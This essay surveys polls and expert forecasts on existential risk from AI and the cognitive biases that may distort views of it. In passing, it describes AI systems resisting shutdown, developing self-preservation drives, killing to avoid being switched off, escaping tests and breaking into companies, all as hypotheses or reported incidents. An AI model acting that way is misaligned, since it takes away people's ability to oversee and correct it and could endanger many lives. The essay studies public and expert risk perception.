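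These minimum overlaps do not show whether people who welcome medical AI worry less than those who don't, because the published results give totals for each question separately and do not break down the answers to one by the answers to the other. Respondents who saw "high risks" were also not necessarily thinking of extinction. When Pew asked the 57% for their main reason, 27% mentioned the loss of human skills and connections, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. One man in the second group worried that governments would be too slow to regulate AI, a

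concern that does not depend on superintelligence. Academic research does not fill the gap, since Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed.

In 2024, 35% of the public but only 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. Greater knowledge of AI may not be why the experts were less worried, since people who expected a disaster may have chosen another career. The experts also knew about AI of every kind, so the comparison cannot show how knowing about narrow systems affects worry.

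Greater awareness of AI goes with different attitudes in different groups. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely than those with no education beyond high school to have heard a lot about AI (60% against 38%), and were also more in favour of using it for forecasts and medicines. Adults under 30 had heard more than those aged 65 or over (62% against 32%), but were also more likely to think AI would make people worse at thinking creatively (61% against 42%). In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them, though most of these users probably had chatbots in mind.

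Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) argues that Americans become more worried about AI as they learn more about it. The organisation, which campaigns for medical research, has repeatedly asked people to choose between two statements, one about AI's potential to improve their lives and the other about its risks to their jobs, privacy and data. Between 2020 and January 2026, the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%. However, each poll used a different sample, and college graduates were more likely than others to choose the benefits. ChatGPT was also released midway through this period, so much of what Americans learned about AI was about general systems rather than those that read mammograms or plan delivery routes.

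## How AI researchers and other practitioners judge the risk

AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is, but a large minority of them see at least a one in ten chance that it will lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If underweighting the risk means thinking it less likely than experts do, checking whether the public does this requires an expert estimate. Group estimates range from about 0.1% to 20%, depending on who counts as an expert and what they were asked.

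### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figure, a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and roughly 15% took part. All of them gave this estimate and then answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

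| What researchers estimated | Number who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI advance, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

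The question about control has the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be likelier than all of them together. This difference could be chance. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or above. On the control question 51% did, compared with 47% on the broader question.

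Some respondents were also much more worried than the median suggests. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

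Like American voters, the researchers were more likely to believe in the danger than to make it a priority. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by Stuart Russell that an advanced system may give its users exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half of the researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but the group did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Fifty-five per cent also said that concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

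The survey took place three years ago, before most of the systems people use today existed. AI Impacts, which runs it, repeated it in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*, a defence of its methods. O'Donovan and colleagues, of University College London, published a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, with about 4,250 participants. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people they contacted took part, and they seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is judging a rival, but a low response rate is a weakness that a large sample does not fix.

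### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether better incentives and longer discussion would improve estimates. It recruited specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a few years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

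The gap was narrower for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which specialists put at 12% and superforecasters at 2.13%. Part of the disagreement was about whether AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would have little reason to devote resources to hunting them down, and that people would fight back. Others replied that an AI might kill to avoid being switched off, that it could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which left out a permanent loss of control. The point about remote people is a good argument against extinction, but it doesn't address that loss of control.

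Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. People who were good at this tended to give lower risks. The fifth of AI specialists who predicted best gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, which may only show that they knew one another's views.

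Early evidence suggests that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These figures are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they appear, because a forecaster who expected every advance would score perfectly on a list of advances that happened. Predicting a benchmark score is also a different skill from predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

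### The risk questions of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It asked the panel about catastrophic risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

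| Group | Outcome by 2100 | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 12% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | Hadshar |
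| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Even the figure for the rapid scenario is below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022. The lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried, because the 2026 panel includes many economists and policy specialists and the 2022 group had only 30 AI specialists. In the rapid scenario, the median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

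The panel has also produced a rare direct comparison between experts and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. By the experts' standard, the public underestimates this risk, but the question includes events far less severe than extinction.

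### What the questions mean by catastrophe

Much of the disagreement between headlines comes from different definitions of catastrophe. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. The experts rated the risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median estimate for 2030 was much lower, at most 1%. But a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses could count as catastrophic in the study, whereas the panel defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths.

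Estimates from famous people are also no guide to what the typical researcher thinks, because the typical researcher has never announced a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some of these estimates, which range from Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. It also warns that people mean different things by "doom".

Small changes in wording can shift researchers' forecasts, even when the definition stays almost the same. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Researchers also gave later dates when asked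 for the probability for a given year than when asked for the year for a given probability. Since their forecasts can shift by decades with such changes, researchers probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

Survey results are sometimes misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had actually predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now describes the figure as a predicted share. Somebody could be almost certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario while thinking that scenario very unlikely to be the right description.

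### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge research programme, surveyed 111 AI professionals for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He measured their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with various concepts, but did not ask them to estimate the probability of disaster. About 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted replied. Most respondents were academics, and around 9% worked on AI safety.

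The answers fell into two clusters. People in one tended to see future AI as a tool without drives of its own, which its owners could always switch off, while people in the other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can deserve researchers' attention and still be smaller than campaigners claim.

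Many respondents did not know the standard arguments. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. This idea underlies the last step in the usual argument for existential risk. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

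Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

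A better test is to show people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to change a professional opinion.

A live event had more effect, at least on newcomers. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience arrived already alarmed, with a median answer of 40–60%, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study,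 so the results are hard to generalise to researchers who would never have attended.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the most thorough attempt at persuasion, which involved 22 specialists and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Participants learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but neither side persuaded the other. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some researchers have never worried about the risk, but it can't explain these sceptics' low estimate.

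### Expecting slower progress

The public usually expects slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' median forecasts from the panel's first three surveys, in 2025. The public predicted less progress in 71% of cases and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, the median forecast for driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 was 20% among experts and 12% among the public.

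The difference was larger for long software tasks, which are more directly relevant to whether a system can act without help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

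Experts may also underestimate how fast AI is advancing. In the same survey, from April and May 2026, experts predicted that AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of the year, and the public predicted 3 hours. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which runs the benchmark, had announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

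To see how slower expectations could lower perceived risk, suppose that someone accepts the expert panel's figures of 2% for a slow world and 10% for a rapid one. If q is the probability of rapid progress, and we ignore anything in between, the overall risk of catastrophe is

q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

The overall risk comes to 8% with a three in four chance of rapid progress, and 4% with a one in four chance. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be, while one estimates half as much risk as the other because they expect it to arrive later or not at all. Slow progress also leaves more time to write laws and fix faults, which panel members on both sides gave as a reason speed matters.

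The 2022 tournament seems to show the same thing. When participants had to assume that general AI would exist by 2070, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median specialist's rose from 2% to 6%. However, as Hadshar quotes it, the follow-up question asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so the wording might explain the whole rise in their estimate.

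How fast people expect AI to progress can only partly explain how they view its risk. Superforecasters expected AI to manage the eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did, yet 70% of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15%, three times the researchers' 5%. Somebody who expects slow progress but a high risk may distrust the companies, or may not have connected the two questions. Comparing each person's answers on speed and risk would show how much expected speed matters.

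### Practitioners and people who use AI at work

AI practitioners tend to be less gloomy than the public about AI in general. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) compared the two groups using answers from 2025. Its final sample had 76 academics and industry professionals who worked on AI and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Over the longer term, such as the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

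Half of the AI practitioners Loakman and Lin surveyed expected AI to do more harm than good, but the participants were recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people exchange surveys. Most were European, and 30% of the "public" group worked in technology outside AI. Only 33% of the practitioners were positive about the longer term, whereas 56% of AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey expected a positive effect on the United States. Loakman and Lin did not ask about extinction, so their results show a difference in mood but do not measure views on existential risk.

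The complaint also covers practitioners who use narrow AI in other fields, but there is almost no evidence about their views. None of these surveys gives separate results for clinicians, logistics managers or climate scientists. A radiologist may know a great deal about how a system analyzes mammograms and have no particular view on whether a future system could escape control, but this is speculation.

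The nearest substitutes are specialists in other subjects. Grace and colleagues report that experts on nuclear and biological risks in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, close to the AI specialists' 3%. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. So profession may affect forecasts less than one would expect. But all these people had agreed to spend hours forecasting AI or global catastrophes, unlike most hospital doctors and warehouse managers.

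### Reasons to discount the alarm

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. The survey of 2,778 researchers drew this suspicion early, and Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 85% of the invited researchers did not take part, so their views are unknown.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that fear of extinction did not draw people to its survey. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have joined out of fear, had the same 5% median as everyone else. This also counts against Field's theory, because these respondents should be among the least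 familiar with the arguments.

Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is zero, about 1,000 published AI researchers still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The typical researcher would then not be worried, but the worry would still extend well beyond a handful of campaigners.

Other surveys have less protection against selection bias. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier survey from 2019, found that academics were more likely to reply than people in industry, and that respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major cause, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who choose AI safety as a career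 have usually decided beforehand that the danger is serious, so their alarm isn't independent confirmation of it.

Self-interest can also inflate alarm. Safety organisations need donors to believe in the danger, and a company may not mind if customers think its product is frighteningly powerful. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% in interviews while continuing to build AI. This behaviour doesn't settle how sincere the executives are, since they might not fully believe their own numbers, or they might believe them and expect a rival to build the same thing if they stop.

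### Reasons to discount the calm

The same suspicions apply to researchers who see little danger. Their pay and reputation depend on AI continuing to advance, and, as Kestin and Soares note, people who see little danger may be more likely to become AI researchers.

The other reason is that AI researchers' training is narrow. Spending ten years making image recognition more accurate does not necessarily teach someone whether a future system would resist being switched off, or whether governments and companies would notice in time. Those questions are partly about systems that do not exist yet and partly about politics. Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI researchers may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. Field found that safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods, so the same objection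 applies to them.

Superforecasters have less to gain from either answer than the other groups. They gave the lowest estimate of extinction risk in the tournament, and they have probably underestimated how fast AI would improve. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave the largest share to work on AI risk.

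## Psychological reasons for giving the risk too little or too much weight

People can misjudge a risk even when they have no stake in the answer. For fifty years, psychologists have documented errors most people make when estimating dangers, and each side in the argument over AI can find some that seem to explain why the other side is wrong.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, gave the first full account of how cognitive biases might distort people's views of extinction. Most of the biases he described would make people worry too little. He noted that nobody had done experiments on the psychology of existential risk, so he relied on studies of subjects such as floods, birds and insurance. Psychologists have since run some such experiments.

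### No past case to recall

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most said more begin with R, although more have it third, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park". Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind is called the availability heuristic. It also affects how people judge danger. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched the selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

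Nobody can remember a human extinction, so the availability heuristic should make people underestimate the chance of one. Yudkowsky compares this with research on flood plains, where residents turned down even heavily subsidised insurance and seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible. Someone who has seen chatbots invent facts and AI agents break into a few companies might likewise assume AI can do nothing worse.

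But the break-ins also give people examples to recall. Newspapers report an AI agent that escapes a test but not the thousands that follow instructions, which could make people overestimate the danger. Researchers therefore cannot tell from availability whether people were too calm before the break-ins or are too worried now.

### Insensitivity to the number of victims

In a 1993 study, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects their answer.

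People's concern about a risk to human lives does not grow in proportion to its size. When researchers made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600 times larger, people were willing to pay only four times as much to remove it. If people react to AI in this way, a disaster that kills 8 billion people will seem much less than eight times as bad as one that kills a billion.

Extinction also differs from other disasters in being permanent, which was central to Bostrom's definition. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether this matters to people, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those who did whether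 the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Each of the 1,251 participants saw one of five versions, chosen at random. Schubert and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 855 people in the United States.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
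|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if anyone survives, humanity eventually enjoys a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the first version were statistically significant except the one for the sterilisation version in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' immediate suffering and overlook the lost future. The zebra and sterilisation versions reduce that suffering, and the last two draw attention to the future.

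This seems right but incomplete, because the majority's answer to the first version may not be a mistake. The first difference is the death of 80% of humanity and the second is the death of the other 20%, so anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first. Half of the British participants still did not find extinction uniquely bad after reading a reminder of the long-term consequences. The share who did was much higher for the last version, partly because participants were promised a future without war or crime, which nobody can guarantee.

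In the experiment, people who work on existential risk answered differently from the public. Of 28 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause and ranked the three outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. They may disagree with the public about what makes extinction bad as much as about how likely it is.

Permanence aside, people do think extinction is bad and worth preventing. In a separate American sample, 78% called it bad, and participants rated how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented at 6 out of 7 on average. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction from any cause would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median American answer was 30%, six times the median estimate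 of its actual likelihood. Among Chinese participants, the median threshold was 40% and the median estimate was 15%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the threshold by making the scale of extinction clearer. Before asking 1,000 Americans about extinction, they asked half of them how likely a risk to a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This roughly halved the median threshold for extinction, from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that people had not fully taken in the number of victims. But it had no measurable effect on how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

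In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%. People may be insensitive to numbers, but this may explain little of the low priority they give to extinction. They may think that living patients and pupils have a stronger claim.

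### Distance, growth and death

Warnings of extinction had not produced a mass movement by late 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological reasons: the danger seems remote from people's lives, people have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and they avoid thinking about death. The Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations produced the paper jointly. Its authors design campaigns, so they know the practical problem well but also have a professional interest in the conclusion that better messages would solve it.

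The evidence cited for the claim that people ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives comes from memory research. In a 1977 experiment, people judged adjectives in various ways and later remembered best the ones they had considered as descriptions of themselves. This gives the claim little direct support. Research on climate change is more relevant, since it links inaction to a sense that the harm is far off in time or will happen to strangers. If people also have a limited capacity for worry, as some experiments have tried to test, nearer problems would take up more of it. Still, giving less weight to a distant danger is sometimes sensible, because there is more time to deal with it.

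The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is stronger. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially rising pollution index and asked them to predict later values. Most guesses were far too low. In later studies, highly educated people made the same error, even when they knew about it.

Suppose the longest task an AI system can reliably complete starts at three hours and doubles every six months. After two years, it would be 48 hours. Someone who sees the first increase of three hours and expects the same increase every six months would predict only 15 hours. The public does expect slower progress on long tasks than experts do, which is consistent with this error. However, growth that looks exponential often levels off, so expecting AI progress to level off is not a mathematical mistake.

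The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. In a 1989 experiment, American judges set bail in a hypothetical prostitution case. Those who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. More than a dozen laboratories later tried and failed to reproduce another of the theory's classic results. Being harsh to a defendant is also quite different from ignoring a warning, and Schubert's participants were willing to say that extinction must be prevented. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

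Yudkowsky adds that people take their cue from one another. In experiments from the 1960s, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming in under the door, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone but sees colleagues carry on as usual may conclude that the warning is not serious. This was probably a better explanation in 2006 than it is now, because the heads of AI companies have since called for slower development.

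### Dread and the unknown

The best-known research on why some dangers frighten people more than others began with a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, participants rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic could summarise most of them with two dimensions.

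*Operational Research* (2023) lists what goes into two dimensions of risk, dread and the unknown. A risk scores high on dread if people cannot control it, if it could kill many at once, and if its consequences are fatal or horrifying. It scores high on the unknown if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to take effect.

The closest thing to a measurement for AI systems comes from Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*. They asked 923 Swiss adults to rate the risk from errors in 17 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not measure dread or unfamiliarity, or ask about an uncontrolled general AI, so the positions in the middle two columns are estimates based on Slovic's definitions.

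| System | Dread | Unknown | Rated risk from errors in the nearest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic algorithm | Medium: an error can kill, but usually one patient at a time | Medium: patients often do not know that a provider uses it | 72 (medical diagnosis) |
| Delivery system | Low for planning routes, higher for driving a truck | Low: people notice a late parcel or a crash at once | 71 (driving a car) |
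| Climate model | Low: it only makes predictions | Fairly high: errors may take decades to show | 41 (weather forecast) |
| Uncontrolled general AI | Very high: nobody can stop it and everyone could die | Very high: it is new and even specialists do not fully understand it | None |

Driving and weather forecasting only loosely match logistics and climate work. Driving a car is much more dangerous than choosing the order of a van's stops, and a weather forecast can be checked within days, unlike a long-term climate projection. Still, the ratings show that people distinguish sharply between narrow uses of AI. Michel and Siegrist also asked how the work should be divided between humans and AI, on a scale from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Weather forecasting got 62, medical diagnosis 33 and driving 28.

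An uncontrolled general AI is an extreme case of both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's research predicts that people will fear it more than a narrow system with the same expected deaths. If only expected deaths mattered, this would give the risk too much weight. But two sources of dread, the lack of control and the possibility of killing everyone at once, are also the main reasons for calling the risk existential. Unfamiliarity is a worse guide to danger, since many new technologies turn out to be safe.

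The evidence for the unknown dimension is also weaker than its fame suggests. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI, on nine characteristics. They found one strong dimension, consisting mostly of dread, that had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought the hazards were. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and some ratings of novelty and uncertainty were at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. General AI may therefore frighten people mainly because it could be fatal and uncontrollable.

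Liking a technology can have the opposite effect. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people tend to see useful technologies as safer. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which telling people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power changed their estimates of its risks, although the information had no bearing on those risks. By this reasoning, a helpful chatbot or a successful cancer scan could make people too relaxed about AI in general. However, YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools worried more about extinction than people who never used them, which does not fit this explanation well.

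### Vivid pictures and films

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines "probability neglect" as the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, which stirs less emotion, they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

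Detail can have a similar effect through the conjunction fallacy, which YouGov blamed for some inconsistent answers in its 2023 poll. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip. They may have offered the least for the widest cover because an attack on a particular flight is easier to picture. A detailed story about an AI that escapes from a laboratory and releases a virus could likewise seem more probable than the general claim that AI might kill everyone.

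*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a direct test with short stories about AI. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them so that they differed only in the feature under study. They concluded that the usual findings about risk communication seem to apply to AI. This conclusion is useful to campaigners, but a story that raises concern may either correct an underestimate of the risk or create an overestimate.

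Films provide the most vivid pictures. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited *The Terminator* as if it were a documentary, and attributed this partly to anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting point influences a guess. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at a low number and 45% when it had stopped at 65. A film about killer robots might influence people's estimates of AI risk more than a random number influenced these guesses.

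Films may also make the danger harder to believe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that Hollywood's many films about the end of the world might make it harder to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen. Someone who associates AI takeover with the Terminator films might fear it or laugh at it.

### Do warnings of extinction put people off?

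In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

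This is decent evidence about which theme to put on a leaflet. It is much weaker evidence that warnings of extinction fail, because the method only ranks messages against one another. There was no comparison group that saw no messages, so even the lowest-ranked message could have persuaded many people. Each theme also had only three messages. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy line about extinction could have done the same for its theme. The test also did not measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition.

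The results also do not show that people avoid extinction messages because the messages remind them of death or because extinction seems distant. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as having changed public opinion. They attribute this to an audience that had grown up with memories of the Second World War and pictures of Hiroshima. This may be true, but if reminders of death put people off, a film full of mass death should still have done so.

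In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to report some effect. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that most people refuse to think about the subject.

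The campaigners' account of public opinion is also doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60%. An online post that makes much the same argument, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both claims predate the sharp rise in unprompted awareness in August 2026. The November votes on data centres are better evidence for the campaigners, because opponents mostly cited local, visible problems, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* would predict.

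### A book talk at Harvard

The audience at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 chose to spend an hour hearing about extinction from AI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the rest of the hour.

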